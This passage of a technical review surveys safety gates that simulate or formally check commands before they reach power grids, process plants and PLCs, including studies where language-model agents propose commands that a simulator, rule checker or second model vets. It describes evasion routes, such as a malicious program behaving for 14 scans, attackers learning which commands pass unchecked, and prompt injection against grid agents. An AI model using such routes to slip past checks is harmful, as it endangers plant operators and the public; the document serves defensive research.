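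For the 25-minute stop, the search could start with a consumption of 0.05 throughout, where the robustness is +0.10 metres. Raising consumption to 0.055 for the first five minutes lowers the robustness to +0.07. Raising it for the second, third and fourth five minutes as well, one at a time in turn, lowers the robustness to +0.04, +0.01 and then −0.02, which is a violation. The search finds this violation in five runs, whereas random sampling with independent five-minute periods would need about 110 on average.

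A violation found this way is a good reason to refuse the command, and the gate can show the proposer which conditions cause it. But if the search finds nothing, it may have missed a violation. Its results also can't be used to estimate the probability of failure, because it did not choose its runs at random.

Falsification works worst when robustness doesn't fall as the search gets closer to a failure. If the tank overflows only when a certain valve sticks, robustness stays high in every run where the valve works, so nothing guides the search towards the fault. The search can also get stuck at conditions where every small change raises robustness, even though very different conditions would break the rule. Falsification is therefore better used to find new worst cases for the gate's list than as the only basis for releasing a command.

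### Enclosing every possible run

Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the plant could be in at each moment. If the whole set obeys the rules at all times, so does every run within the stated bounds.

Take one minute of the pump stop, starting from exactly 3.0 metres. The inflow is 0.02 cubic metres per second and the outflow is anywhere from 0.045 to 0.055, so the tank loses between 0.025 and 0.035 cubic metres per second. Over a minute that is 1.5 to 2.1 cubic metres, or 0.030 to 0.042 metres of depth. The level is then somewhere between 2.958 and 2.970 metres. The next step applies the same losses to both ends of the range:

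```
[low, high]     →  [low − 0.042, high − 0.030]
[3.000, 3.000]  →  [2.958, 2.970]  →  [2.916, 2.940]  →  …
```

After 25 minutes the range is 1.95 to 2.25 metres. Part of it is below the limit, so the gate rejects the 25-minute stop. With a 22-minute stop, the range at the end of the half hour is 2.028 to 2.388 metres, and the stop passes. The calculation covers every pattern of consumption within the bounds, including ones that swing from one extreme to the other each minute, without assuming which patterns are likely. If the sensor gives the starting level only to within a centimetre, the calculation can start from 2.99 to 3.01 metres, which makes every later range a centimetre wider at each end. It does not cover consumption outside the bounds, such as 0.056.

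For the tank, this gives the same answer as the single worst-case run. Reachability analysis is more useful when nobody knows what the worst case is, but its ranges can then become too wide. Suppose a pump moves between 0.9 and 1.1 cubic metres from one tank to another. Whatever leaves the first tank arrives in the second, but an analysis that tracks each level as a separate range also includes the impossible case where the first loses 1.1 and the second gains only 0.9. The next step starts from this enlarged set, so the error grows, and the gate may refuse safe commands. Software can keep track of how the two levels are linked, but this takes more computing.

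The ARCH results include an extreme example from a related method, which divides the plant's states into cells and calculates bounds on the probability of staying safe. The task was to keep a room within half a degree of 20 °C for six time steps, using a building model with seven quantities. The tool IntervalMDP.jl took almost two hours to design a controller using 4.9 million cells. Its guaranteed lower bound on the probability of success was below one in ten billion, which is correct but too low to be useful. SySCoRe first reduced the model to two quantities, accounted for the error this introduced, and obtained a probability of up to 97% in 71 seconds. Abate and colleagues note that implementations of this building model differ, so the two results may not be strictly comparable.

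### Setting the margin from past errors

The methods so far vary the conditions but take the simulator's equations as given. Conformal prediction instead sets the gate's safety margin from a record of how wrong earlier predictions were. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to temporal-logic rules. For each past run, they calculate a score:

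```
score = predicted robustness − actual robustness
```

A positive score means the prediction was too optimistic. With the K scores sorted from smallest to largest, the margin, C, is the score whose position is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up, where δ is the failure probability the designer accepts. A gate would release a command only if the command's predicted robustness is greater than C.

If the new run comes from the same source as the K old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the K + 1 places in the ranking, so it exceeds C with probability at most δ. This holds for any predictor, but a poor one produces a larger margin.

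With 99 past runs and δ = 5%, C is the 95th smallest score. The 25-minute stop has a predicted robustness of +0.10 metres, so it passes if C is 0.08 and fails if C is 0.12. The method needs at least 19 past runs for δ = 5% and 99 for δ = 1%. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the margin is infinite and the gate rejects every command.

Lindemann and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16 fighter with a rule much like the tank's: the altitude must stay at or above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 runs to set the margin, with δ = 5%. In 96 of 100 new runs, the prediction was too optimistic by no more than C, and every run that the method approved obeyed the rule.

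The guarantee holds only on average over all runs. A gate could meet a 5% target over a year and still be wrong about most commands on the few hottest days. The 5% is also a share of all proposals, not of released commands. If the gate releases only one proposal in ten, up to half of the released commands could break the rule without violating the guarantee.

It also requires the past runs to be representative, which is difficult for a gate that learns from its own records. Refused commands never run, so the records contain no actual outcomes for the commands that looked most dangerous.

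In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) set the margin using 2,000 simulated flights, then tested it on flights with slightly more random variation in altitude (a standard deviation of 3.5 feet instead of 3). The ordinary margin missed its target of covering 80% of these flights, but their corrected margin met it.

The correction uses an upper limit, ε, on how much the two sets of conditions differ. One measure of the difference is the largest gap between any event's probabilities under the two sets. In the flight example, ε was 0.142, which moves the margin from about the 80th percentile of the scores to the 94th. If ε is at least δ, no finite margin is enough. A gate with a 5% target therefore cannot allow for a difference of five percentage points or more, however many past runs it has.

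This approach also requires knowing ε. In a second test, with a robot arm, Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs under each set of conditions. A plant operator will rarely have hundreds of runs to estimate it from when conditions are new.

### Checking a whole control program

Sometimes the proposal is a new controller program instead of a single command. Many plants use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that repeat a cycle, called a scan, many times a second. In each scan, the PLC reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. A program may run for years and respond to sensor readings that nobody anticipated, so a single half-hour rollout tests little of its behavior.

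In *A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code*, McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues (2014) describe a device they built that sits on the connection to the PLC and checks each new program before the PLC can run it. Testing every input is impractical because a single whole-number input can have over four billion values. The Trusted Safety Verifier (TSV) therefore uses symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and follows each path through the program.

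One of their examples is a program that halves its input if the input is above 10, then adds 6 to get the output. The rule is that the output must never be above 12. There are two paths:

- If the input is above 10, the output is input/2 + 6, which breaks the rule when the input is above 12.
- If the input is 10 or less, the output is input + 6, which breaks the rule when the input is above 6.

Four ranges of input now cover all the possible values, and two of them break the rule.

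TSV then links scans together in a graph, because a program can carry values from one scan to the next. A timer in the program may expire at any point, so the graph includes both the case where it has expired and the case where it hasn't. A model checker then searches the graph exhaustively for any path that breaks a rule. The rules are written in linear temporal logic, which is related to STL but measures time in scans instead of minutes. If TSV finds a violation, it blocks the program and gives the operator an input that triggers the violation.

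McLaughlin and colleagues tried TSV on six programs. Among other things, the rules required that crossing streets never have green lights together, that an assembly arm not come down until the belt stops, and that trains never get conflicting routes. They also altered the traffic-light program so that it turned both directions green after one normal cycle. TSV found the fault and identified the instruction that caused it.

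The checks took under three minutes on average when TSV looked ten scans ahead, but the time rises steeply with the number of scans. For the traffic lights, building the graph on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, took about a minute for ten scans and 17 minutes for 14. Building the 14-scan graph took two minutes on a desktop computer. These delays matter little for a program that engineers load once, since the old program keeps running in the meantime.

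A malicious program could obey every rule for 14 scans and break one on the fifteenth. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest also rejecting any program that can produce a longer sequence of outputs without repeating itself. A newer alternative is k-induction, which *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) uses to prove rules for an unlimited number of scans. It first shows that the program obeys the rule for its first k scans, then that any k scans in a row that obey the rule are followed by another that does. The second step can fail even for a safe program, and the tool then has to try a larger k.

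TSV covers every input but does not model the plant. It can prove that a program never turns off both pumps together, but not that the tank stays above two metres, because that depends on how pumping affects the level. A simulation gate models the plant but does not cover every input, so a plant could use TSV when engineers load a program and the gate for each supervisory command afterwards. TSV also cannot detect forged sensor readings or a PLC whose built-in software an attacker has replaced.

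### Control programs written by AI

Language models now write PLC programs, and researchers check the results in similar ways. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent can declare a program finished only after it has passed a review against the requirements, compiled, and behaved correctly on a running controller with test inputs. Any edit cancels all earlier passes, because even a small change can break something that worked.

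In one case, a refinery controller needed a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed. The agent's first program compiled but used 2,500 for both. The test on the running controller exposed the error, and the agent corrected it.

Across seven language models, an average of 72.6% of SemaPLC's programs passed a separate formal check on 117 tasks, compared with 63.9% for the best earlier system. A program passed if the checker could verify at least 80% of its required properties, so some passing programs had properties that were unverified or false. This threshold would be too lenient for a gate, which must ensure that every safety rule holds.

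The checker was particularly weak on timers. In a separate set of programs, it reached no conclusion on any of the 174 properties of those with timers, mostly because it could not translate them or did not support the patterns they used. Tu and colleagues count such results as failures. This is right for a safety check, but it means a refusal may reflect the checker's limits rather than a fault in the program.

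*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead ran AI-written programs with a simulated plant that responded to them. It turned 100 tasks into 473 cases by varying the starting state, equipment speeds and outside requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones. Of the cases where its program had passed a basic check of format, inputs and outputs, 37% still ended in failure or a broken safety rule.

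Varying the equipment's speed exposes faults that a single run would miss. In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. The program works if the gripper closes quickly, but if it closes more slowly, still within the permitted range of speeds, the lift leaves the workpiece behind. The simulated runs still cover only a selection of cases, and Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated plant with measurements from real equipment.

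They also found a program that had passed a formal check against rules written by the same AI system. The program was supposed to hand a workpiece to a receiver, but it would not release the workpiece until the receiver confirmed having it. The receiver could not confirm until the gripper let go, so the program waited forever. The check missed this because the rules contained the same mistake. Exploring more runs would not have helped, because the program did exactly what the rules required. Someone other than the program's author should therefore write the rules, or at least test them against a model of the plant.

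## How well has this worked in power grids?

Grid operators already run many simulations, but mostly on a schedule rather than before each command. In the control room, a program called a state estimator combines measurements from across the network into a consistent estimate of voltages and power flows. A second program, contingency analysis, uses that estimate to simulate the loss of one element at a time, such as a line, transformer or generator, and calculates where the power would flow instead. Engineers also run power-flow studies before taking equipment out of service for planned work.

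These calculations help operators follow the N−1 rule, which requires that a grid with N elements always be able to keep working after the loss of any one of them. After a loss, operators have 30 minutes to prepare for the next, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which investigated the North American blackout of 2003.

N−1 is stricter than the rule in the two-line example, which only required each line to stay within its rating. At the evening peak, losing either line would overload the other, so the grid violates N−1 before anyone sends a command. At night, opening one line is safe under the simpler rule, but the town loses power if the other line then fails. A gate that enforces N−1 has to simulate the command and then each possible loss of a single component after it. It would block the command to open the line even at night, unless the town had another supply.

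The sixth version of *Transmission Operations*, a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires every transmission operator to ensure that a "Real-time Assessment" takes place at least every 30 minutes, and to act on any exceeded limit it reveals. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) explains that this assessment is a human judgement about present conditions and what would happen after a loss, based on results from the state estimator and contingency analysis. The standard does not require a simulation before each switching command, so if an operator opens a line just after one assessment, the next mandatory one may be almost half an hour away.

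### Two blackouts

A few minutes after 16:00 on 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). At 15:05, the grid around Cleveland and Akron could still have survived any one of more than 800 contingencies, including the loss of the first important line to fail.

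At 14:02 a line in southern Ohio touched a tree and disconnected. It lay outside the area that the regional coordinator, MISO, monitored, so MISO's operators did not know it was out. MISO's data no longer matched the real network, and its state estimator, which should have tracked the deterioration, could not produce usable results later that afternoon, when operators needed them most. The Task Force found that the loss of this line did not itself cause the later failures.

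FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland, had monitoring equipment that did not adequately alert operators to changing conditions. It had also never done the planning studies that would have revealed how vulnerable the area was to voltage collapse. Investigators were later able to simulate the area's power flows. Their model of conditions at 15:05 came within 3.6% of the measured flows on five important lines.

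A gate should refuse ordinary commands when its state estimator is broken, but that would not have prevented the 2003 blackout, because lines were failing without anyone commanding them to open. Operators needed to act, and a gate that refused everything might have stopped them. Control rooms therefore need a way to judge the grid's condition without their usual tools. NERC has published guidance on making the half-hourly assessment after losing contingency analysis, or even the whole energy management system. T&D World's *FERC, NERC, Regional Entity Staff Make Recommendations for Grid Operating Assessments* reports that a later review by US regulators and NERC, which included discussions with nine operators, concluded that they were prepared for limited failures of their tools or data.

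The European disturbance of 4 November 2006 is closer to the problem a gate addresses. The German operator E.ON Netz had planned to switch off a high-voltage line between Diele and Conneforde from 01:00 to 05:00 on 5 November, and the grid companies involved had prepared for it. E.ON Netz then moved the switching to the evening of 4 November. The *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, the association of continental grid operators, found that E.ON Netz told the other companies very late and that nobody checked whether the grid would be secure at the new time. E.ON Netz also gave no specific attention to the different protection settings at the two ends of another heavily loaded line.

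According to UCTE (2007), the grid met the security standards until the line was switched off. Lines then disconnected one after another, and more than 15 million households lost power. The network split into three areas, each with too much or too little generation, according to the European regulators' group ERGEG. The earlier preparation was for a different hour, with different power flows. A simulation at the moment of switching would have used the right flows, but it would also have needed the correct protection settings.

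### Predicting the effect of a command on the network

Someone who breaks into a control centre's network can send well-formed commands to open breakers. *Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks in Power Grids* (Lin, Slagell and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that detects such commands by their physical effect. A network monitor reads messages in DNP3, a communication protocol common in power grids. It ignores requests that only read data and extracts the details of commands that change something, such as which breakers to open. A power-flow program then calculates the new flows, and the system flags the command if any line would exceed its limit. Other monitors in the substations compare local measurements and commands with those seen at the control centre, in case an intruder has altered them on the way.

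Routine contingency analysis does not cover these attacks, because an attacker can open several lines at once. The largest test network had more than 3,300 lines, which gives over six billion possible combinations of three lines. Checking only the lines that an actual command would open takes 200 milliseconds, while checking every combination of three in advance would take about 39 years.

Even that speed required a shortcut. The power-flow equations are nonlinear, so the standard method starts from a guess and improves it in repeated steps, called iterations, until the remaining error is small enough. A common approximation, confusingly called DC power flow although it describes an alternating-current grid, needs only one step. It is very fast, but Lin and colleagues cite errors of up to 35%. Their own method keeps the accurate equations and saves time in three ways:

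- It starts from the grid's last known state, which is usually a good guess.
- It stops at a coarser precision, one thousandth of a unit instead of one millionth.
- It limits the number of iterations according to the command. Engineers first record how many iterations the full calculation needs for the loss of each line alone. For a command that opens several lines, the limit is the average of their numbers, so lines that need 3, 4 and 5 iterations give a limit of 4.

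In the tests, this method took two to four iterations, while the full calculation took up to ten, or fifty when it failed to reach a solution.

The researchers used three small standard networks, with 24, 30 and 39 buses (points where lines, generators and consumers connect), and a 2,736-bus model of the Polish grid in summer 2004. Opening ten random lines in the Polish model seldom caused an overload, but opening three lines that were already above 70% of their limits overloaded another line in more than 90% of attempts. An attacker therefore needs some knowledge of the grid but only has to open a few breakers.

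The full calculation took about 600 milliseconds for the Polish grid, and the adaptive one took less than 200. The system lets the breaker open as commanded, and the relay closes it again if the analysis finds the command malicious. Lin and colleagues chose this design because they thought it too difficult to intercept every normal operation and finish the analysis first. It reuses a feature of many relays, which already reclose a breaker automatically after a lightning strike. Opening takes up to 167 milliseconds and the reclosing timer runs for 500, so the analysis has up to 667 milliseconds. The adaptive calculation's speed matters because the full one would finish with only about 67 milliseconds to spare.

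The reclosing scheme is weaker than a gate because the grid has to withstand about two-thirds of a second with the lines open. It is also weaker because, if the analysis crashes, the relay receives no instruction to reclose and a harmful command stays in effect. A gate should refuse a command when its checker fails. The evidence for the scheme is only a comparison of times, since the experiments ran on simulated grids without real relays.

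### What the error rates mean

The detailed results show no false positives on the Polish and 39-bus networks. The paper's summary mentions the Polish grid in the same sentence as a 0.78% false positive rate, but that rate was the worst case, from the 30-bus network. The 0.01% false negative rate in that sentence is an average.

Even a rate of 0.78% would be a problem in daily use, because almost every command is legitimate. In the test setup, a breaker command arrived every 100 seconds on average, which would be 315,360 a year. Suppose that exactly one of them would overload a line:

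```
false alarms per year  = 315,359 × 0.0078 ≈ 2,460
real alarms per year   = 1 × 0.9999       ≈ 1
```

Only one alarm in about 2,460 would be real, and operators would see almost seven false alarms a day. Each false alarm would interrupt their work, because the relay would reclose a breaker they had meant to open. To open it, they would have to turn the detection off, resend the command and turn the detection back on. The grid would therefore lose this protection several times a day, and operators might be tempted to leave it off.

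The actual number of false alarms would probably be lower. The tests included large disturbances, with generation and demand changing by up to 50%. Ordinary switching more often leaves lines well below their limits, where a small calculation error does not change whether a command is judged safe. The false alarms on the 30-bus network are also avoidable, because the full calculation usually takes less than 10 milliseconds on a network that small, which makes the approximation that caused them unnecessary. The approximation is useful on a large grid, and the tests found no false alarms there. But at 315,360 commands a year, even a rate of 0.01%, which tests could easily miss, would produce about 32 false alarms a year.

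The 0.01% false negative rate measures only the error from taking fewer iterations, because Lin and colleagues counted a result as correct if it agreed with the full calculation on the same network data. It does not include errors from wrong line ratings, faulty measurements or outdated information about which breakers are open. The rate is also an average over many test disturbances, so it does not predict how the system would do against an attacker who has a copy of the network model and searches for commands that the approximation misclassifies.

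### Simulating the seconds after a command

Both versions of this calculation find only the flows after the grid has settled. In *Securing Substations through Command Authentication Using On-the-fly Simulation of Power System Dynamics*, Mashima, Chen and colleagues show what this can miss by disconnecting one generator in a 37-bus model. The settled state showed no problems, with the most heavily loaded line at 81% of its limit and every voltage normal. But a simulation of the seconds before the grid settled showed its frequency falling from 60 hertz to 58.62, then recovering to about 59.8.

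The paper compares this with two criteria from western North America. The frequency should not stay below 59.6 hertz, or 59.0 hertz for more severe events, for a tenth of a second or longer. In the simulation it was below 59.6 hertz for over 13 seconds and below 59.0 hertz for over seven. Steady-state calculations also leave out cascades, in which automatic protection disconnects one overloaded element, which overloads the next.

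In their design, a gateway in each substation reports the command to a central computer and holds it until the computer has checked it. The computer runs two 30-second simulations, one with the command and one without. It blocks the command if the simulation with the command goes worse, for example because it breaks an additional limit, ends in a blackout, or reaches a blackout sooner. The computer collects its own data by listening to the network, because an intruder may control the machine that operators use to send commands.

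Like OperAItor's comparison with doing nothing, this one is most useful in an emergency. In one test, the grid loses a large generator, and operators respond by disconnecting five groups of consumers, one after another. The simulated results were:

| Groups disconnected | Does the grid break into islands? | Frequency deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, after 6.0 seconds | – |
| 1 | Yes, after 6.3 seconds | – |
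| 2 | Yes, after 6.8 seconds | – |
| 3 | Yes, after 8.6 seconds | – |
| 4 | No | −0.68 Hz |
| 5 | No | −0.49 Hz |

A gate that required every run to stay within limits would have blocked the first three commands, since the grid still breaks apart after each one. The comparison allowed all five commands because each improved on the run before it. It also allowed every recovery command in the four other emergencies that needed them.

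The researchers then added 100 randomly chosen commands to these emergencies, such as opening unrelated breakers. The gate blocked 83 and correctly released the other 17, which did not make the grid unstable. A steady-state check that looked for lines above 90% of their limits caught far fewer than the gate did. In a second model with 42 buses, the gate blocked all 20 harmful commands and released both recovery commands. In all these tests, however, the researchers checked the gate's decisions with the same simulator the gate used to make them. The results therefore do not show how well the gate would work with an inaccurate model of the grid's generators, or of the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries.

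### Too slow for emergencies

One check on the 37-bus model took 859 milliseconds on a desktop computer, including 458 for the simulation. Mashima and colleagues allow one second in total, to cover communication and leave some spare time. But after the loss of a generator in this model, delaying recovery commands by more than about 0.9 seconds causes a violation, so the gate would be about a tenth of a second too slow.

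One proposal is to let some commands through without delay, chosen either at random or by type. Choosing by type seems better because a planned line outage can wait far longer than an emergency disconnection of consumers, but an attacker could then learn which commands the gate will not stop in time. Another option is to simplify the model. Reducing the network to 23 equivalent buses cut the simulation to 298 milliseconds, which would bring the whole check to about 0.7 seconds, excluding communication time, but the smaller model loses some detail.

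Simulating larger grids takes much longer. A 2,000-bus model took on the order of ten seconds, and Mashima and colleagues leave that problem to future work. That delay is acceptable for routine switching, but not for the emergency commands that a blackout would require.

The task is harder still when several commands arrive within a second. The effect of the second command depends on whether the gate releases the first, which is still undecided. The gate therefore simulates both possibilities at once and later discards the wrong one. The number of simulations doubles with each command, so the third needs four pairs and the eleventh would need 1,024. A gate could face this situation in an attack like the one on Ukraine's grid in 2015, when the intruders sent a large number of commands to open breakers. The proposed solution is to treat an unusual burst of commands as an alarm in itself.

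### Trials at utilities

Two projects funded by the US Department of Energy took command checking at least partly out of the laboratory. The department's *Collaborative Defense of Transmission and Distribution Protection and Control Devices* (CODEF) describes the first, which ran from 2013 to 2016 under the equipment maker ABB and cost $3.7 million. In CODEF, relays and other devices in a substation check with one another whether a command makes sense in the grid's present state, and block it if it does not. The check has to be as fast as the grid's protection systems, so CODEF is closer to an interlock that takes the grid's state into account than to a 30-second simulation.

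ABB demonstrated it in March 2016 at an Ameren Illinois substation and in May at the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the US Northwest. Nuqui (2016) reports in a presentation that engineers used many space heaters to imitate a fault on a live test circuit. Fitting the prototypes into commercial relays was difficult, so the team ran them on separate, inexpensive computers connected to the relays.

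The project's plan included adding the technology to commercial products. Three years after the demonstrations, Nuqui wrote in *Cyber Security for Power Grids* (2019) that the tests suggested the technology was ready for field use, but named no product that contained it. ABB meanwhile moved on to similar research for other grid equipment, including high-voltage direct-current links. A further project, described in ABB's *Cyber Resilient Flexible Alternating Current Transmission Systems* (2022), ran until the end of 2021.

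The second project, Cyber-Physical Modeling and Simulation for Situational Awareness (CYMSA), came from Georgia Tech and is closer to a simulation gate. *Cyber Security and Operational Reliability* (Meliopoulos, Cokkinides and colleagues, 2015) describes how the system intercepts each command at the relay, models the surrounding grid from live local data, and calculates what the command would do. It blocks harmful commands and alerts the operator. Because every command must pass through a relay to reach a breaker, remote commands cannot bypass the check. However, a model built from local data may miss effects in distant parts of the grid.

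By December 2016, the team had finished its laboratory demonstration, and the system was fast enough on substation hardware. *Cyber-Physical Modeling & Simulation for Situational Awareness* (Walters, Meliopoulos and colleagues, 2016) lists three planned field demonstrations, the first that same week. Control was to remain offline during the demonstrations for safety. Such a trial can test whether the system reads live data and reaches sensible decisions in time, but not what happens when it blocks a command that operators are relying on.

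Neither project's presentations report routine use by a utility. Walters and colleagues mention obstacles that have little to do with accuracy: real substations differ considerably from the laboratory, utilities want simpler installation, and vendors have to see a market. A utility would also have to accept a new device that can block a legitimate command, in exchange for protection against an event that may never happen there.

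### AI agents for the grid

Language-model agents make the check more urgent, because they can produce harmful commands without an intruder in the control network. Rafy's survey, mentioned earlier, covers five systems:

| System | Main task | Can carry out actions? | Physical check before release, according to Rafy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Deciding how much each generator produces | Yes | None reported |
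| PowerAgent | Running grid workflows | Yes | None reported |
| GridMind | Analysing the grid | Yes | None reported |
| Grid-Agent | Correcting exceeded limits | Yes | Sandbox |
| ChatGrid | Displaying data and answering questions | No | Not applicable |

"None reported" means the publication describes no deterministic check of each action's physical effect. The developers may have one they did not write about. The entry for Grid-Agent is the hardest to interpret. Rafy calls its check an "LM sandbox", a term he otherwise uses for a test environment that a language model imitates. A language model imitating a grid could easily miss an overload. If Grid-Agent's sandbox instead runs a power-flow program, it does perform a physical check, and the label makes the check sound weaker than it is. The survey is also one author's reading of work published in 2024 and 2025, so it does not cover newer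 agents.

Rafy built TwinGridShield as the missing gate and tested it on a 14-bus network. In 500 trials that simulated an agent under attack, the proposer sent 421 unsafe commands. The gate released none of them, while a filter that searched the text for signs of prompt injection let 210 through. In the trials without an attack, the gate released every safe command. A decision typically took 0.18 milliseconds.

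These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The proposer was a random program, rather than a language model, and was set to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time. The gate's own calculation also decided which commands counted as unsafe, so a perfect score shows mainly that the software works as intended. That calculation is the DC approximation, which missed 20% of overloads on the 30-bus network in Lin and colleagues' tests. It would also miss the drop in frequency that Mashima and colleagues found. The gate released unsafe commands when Rafy gave it inaccurate data about the grid. Rafy lists tests with real language models, more accurate power-flow calculations and physical hardware as future work.

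## How well has it worked in process plants and water systems?

Chemical plants and water systems usually change more slowly than power grids, so a gate often has minutes to check a command. Most of the recent research on these systems uses the gate to check language-model agents that respond to equipment faults. False refusals matter as well as false acceptances, because the refused command might have kept the plant running.

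### Studies that led up to OperAItor

In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) built an early version of the loop described above, in which agents revise a remedy until it passes in simulation or the safety system takes over. They tested it on a simulated module that fills three tanks and empties them into a fourth. When a pipe clogged, the agents found a working remedy after a few attempts.

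In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested planning and control separately. For planning, they generated random maps of up to 25 plant states and 300 permitted moves between them, then asked a language model for a route from a fault back to normal operation. A program followed each route and reported any move the map did not allow. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five retries, but the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B did so for only 30% of the largest maps. The check was exact because the map fully described the plant being tested. An ordinary search algorithm could also have found the routes.

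The control test was to hold the average temperature of two small electric heaters steady while a fan cooled one of them. On the real heaters, a conventional controller had an average error of 0.76 degrees and GPT-3.5 had 1.03. On a simulated copy, the errors were 0.21 and 0.62. With the real heaters, GPT-3.5 took an average of 34 seconds to decide, and the heaters kept running in the meantime. By the time it retried a rejected command, the temperatures had moved away from the expected values, which led to more retries and longer delays.

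The language models were also poor simulators. In one example, a model itself calculated a heater's temperature 30 seconds ahead and was 3.3 degrees too high, although the heater warmed by only about half a degree. This is a good reason to leave the prediction to a separate program.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas and colleagues tested a later version of the loop on two simulated plants. On a mixing module, they report success in all 60 runs with GPT-4.1-mini and in 51 of 60 with GPT-4o-mini. Their detailed results cover only 50 runs for each model, ten for each of five faults, and GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of those. When the main pump was worn, GPT-4o-mini switched on everything the recovery needed but also the worn pump. Retries fixed this mistake in fewer than half of the runs where it occurred.

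On a simulated chemical reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. With the cooling valve stuck nearly shut, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten runs, and retries never helped. These failures were not necessarily unsafe, because a fixed fallback took over and the reactor could keep running.

In the study, the monitoring software told the agents which fault had occurred, and the simulator could test remedies only for faults that engineers had already modelled. The study had no runs without the check, so the results measure how often agents found a plan that passed, not how much the check helped.

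### The OperAItor plant

Vyas and Mercangöz designed OperAItor to compare several kinds of check on the same plant. Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a heated reactor. The hydrogen leaves through a vent, and the liquid flows to a distillation column, which separates the acetone from the remaining isopropanol. Vapour from the top of the column condenses and collects in a tank called the reflux drum. About four tonnes of acetone an hour leave the drum as product, and the rest of the liquid flows back into the column.

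The model has 113 variables and eight automatic control loops. Five pumps have standbys that an agent can start. Eleven protective interlocks act independently of the agents, and six of them stop the whole plant. The chemistry is partly invented, since real plants carry out this reaction in the gas phase at much higher temperatures.

Of the 20 fault scenarios, ten have one fault, seven have two and three have three. The faults include failed pumps, a stuck heater, a restricted vent, a misreading pressure sensor, a leaking drum and a loss of cooling in the condenser. The first fault always begins at minute 10. Vyas and Mercangöz first ran each scenario without agents to find out when the plant would stop. It stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios, with the fastest stop about seven minutes after the fault and the slowest just over three hours after. In the test runs, they kept the faults active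 for at least ten minutes beyond the time when the plant would have stopped without agents, so an agent could not succeed by waiting for a repair.

### Five ways of checking a command

Every proposal first had to be in the right format and within the permitted ranges. OperAItor then used one of five configurations:

- No further check: the first valid proposal goes to the plant.
- Language-model judge: a second call to the same model approves or rejects the proposal.
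- Simulation: the gate runs a 30-minute rollout on a copy of the plant.
- Admissibility rules: a program checks the proposal's supporting record without simulating anything.
- Admissibility rules and simulation: the proposal must pass the rules, and then a 30-minute rollout must stay within the protective limits and not lose too much margin.

The admissibility rules come from the framework behind ADMITBench. They require the agent to submit a complete record that cites trusted measurements, names the hazard and lists the required procedural steps. For a setpoint change, these steps include confirming that the control loop is in automatic mode and that its measurement is sound. Misra and colleagues judge the action separately from the diagnosis because a model can identify a cooling fault correctly and still propose a remedy that breaks a procedure or relies on a suspect flow reading. They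 also stress that passing these checks does not certify an action as safe.

The simulation check first tests for a full recovery. The alarms and other signs of the fault must clear and stay clear for at least two minutes of the rollout, without a new high-priority alarm or a breach of the protective limits. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, the first proposal passed this demanding test in only 3% of them.

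If no proposal passes within four attempts, the gate uses the ranking mentioned earlier, which can release the best proposal if it improves on doing nothing. The ranking has five criteria, and each counts only if the earlier ones are tied:

1. A run without a plant stop ranks above a run with one.
2. If every run ends in a stop, a later stop is better.
3. Fewer unmet recovery targets are better.
4. Less time outside the acceptable operating region is better.
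5. A smaller remaining deviation from normal measurements is better.

When the gate releases a proposal on this basis, it schedules another decision for ten minutes later. The other checks have no such ranking. If the judge or the rules reject all four attempts, the agent sends no new command.

### Plant stops in 500 runs

Vyas and Mercangöz used two protocols. In the first, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while the monitoring software detected a fault. In the second, an agent made one decision per fault episode, and another only if a top-priority alarm appeared or a further pump failed. The second protocol also gave the agents clearer feedback on rejected proposals and replaced the language model that diagnosed the fault with a fixed program.

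The first protocol took 100 runs, one for each scenario in each configuration. The second took 400 because it also included three small open models. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. Without agents, there were 18 stops.

| Model | No check | Judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
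| GPT-5 nano, second protocol | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, second protocol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, second protocol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, second protocol | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The agents reduced stops more than simulation did. Under the first protocol, GPT-5 nano halved the number of stops without a check, and simulation then reduced it from nine to five. Under the second protocol, simulation did not change the totals for three models and prevented one stop for the fourth.

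The judge did worse than no check in two of the five rows. It approved some proposals that led to a stop and rejected others that could have helped. A second call to the same model may also repeat the first call's mistakes.

The study also reports savings in dollars, but these mostly reflect the number of stops. It assumes each stop costs $20,000, so the 18 stops in the plant without agents account for $360,000 of the $399,000 gap between that plant and a plant without faults.

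### The leaking drum and the restricted vent

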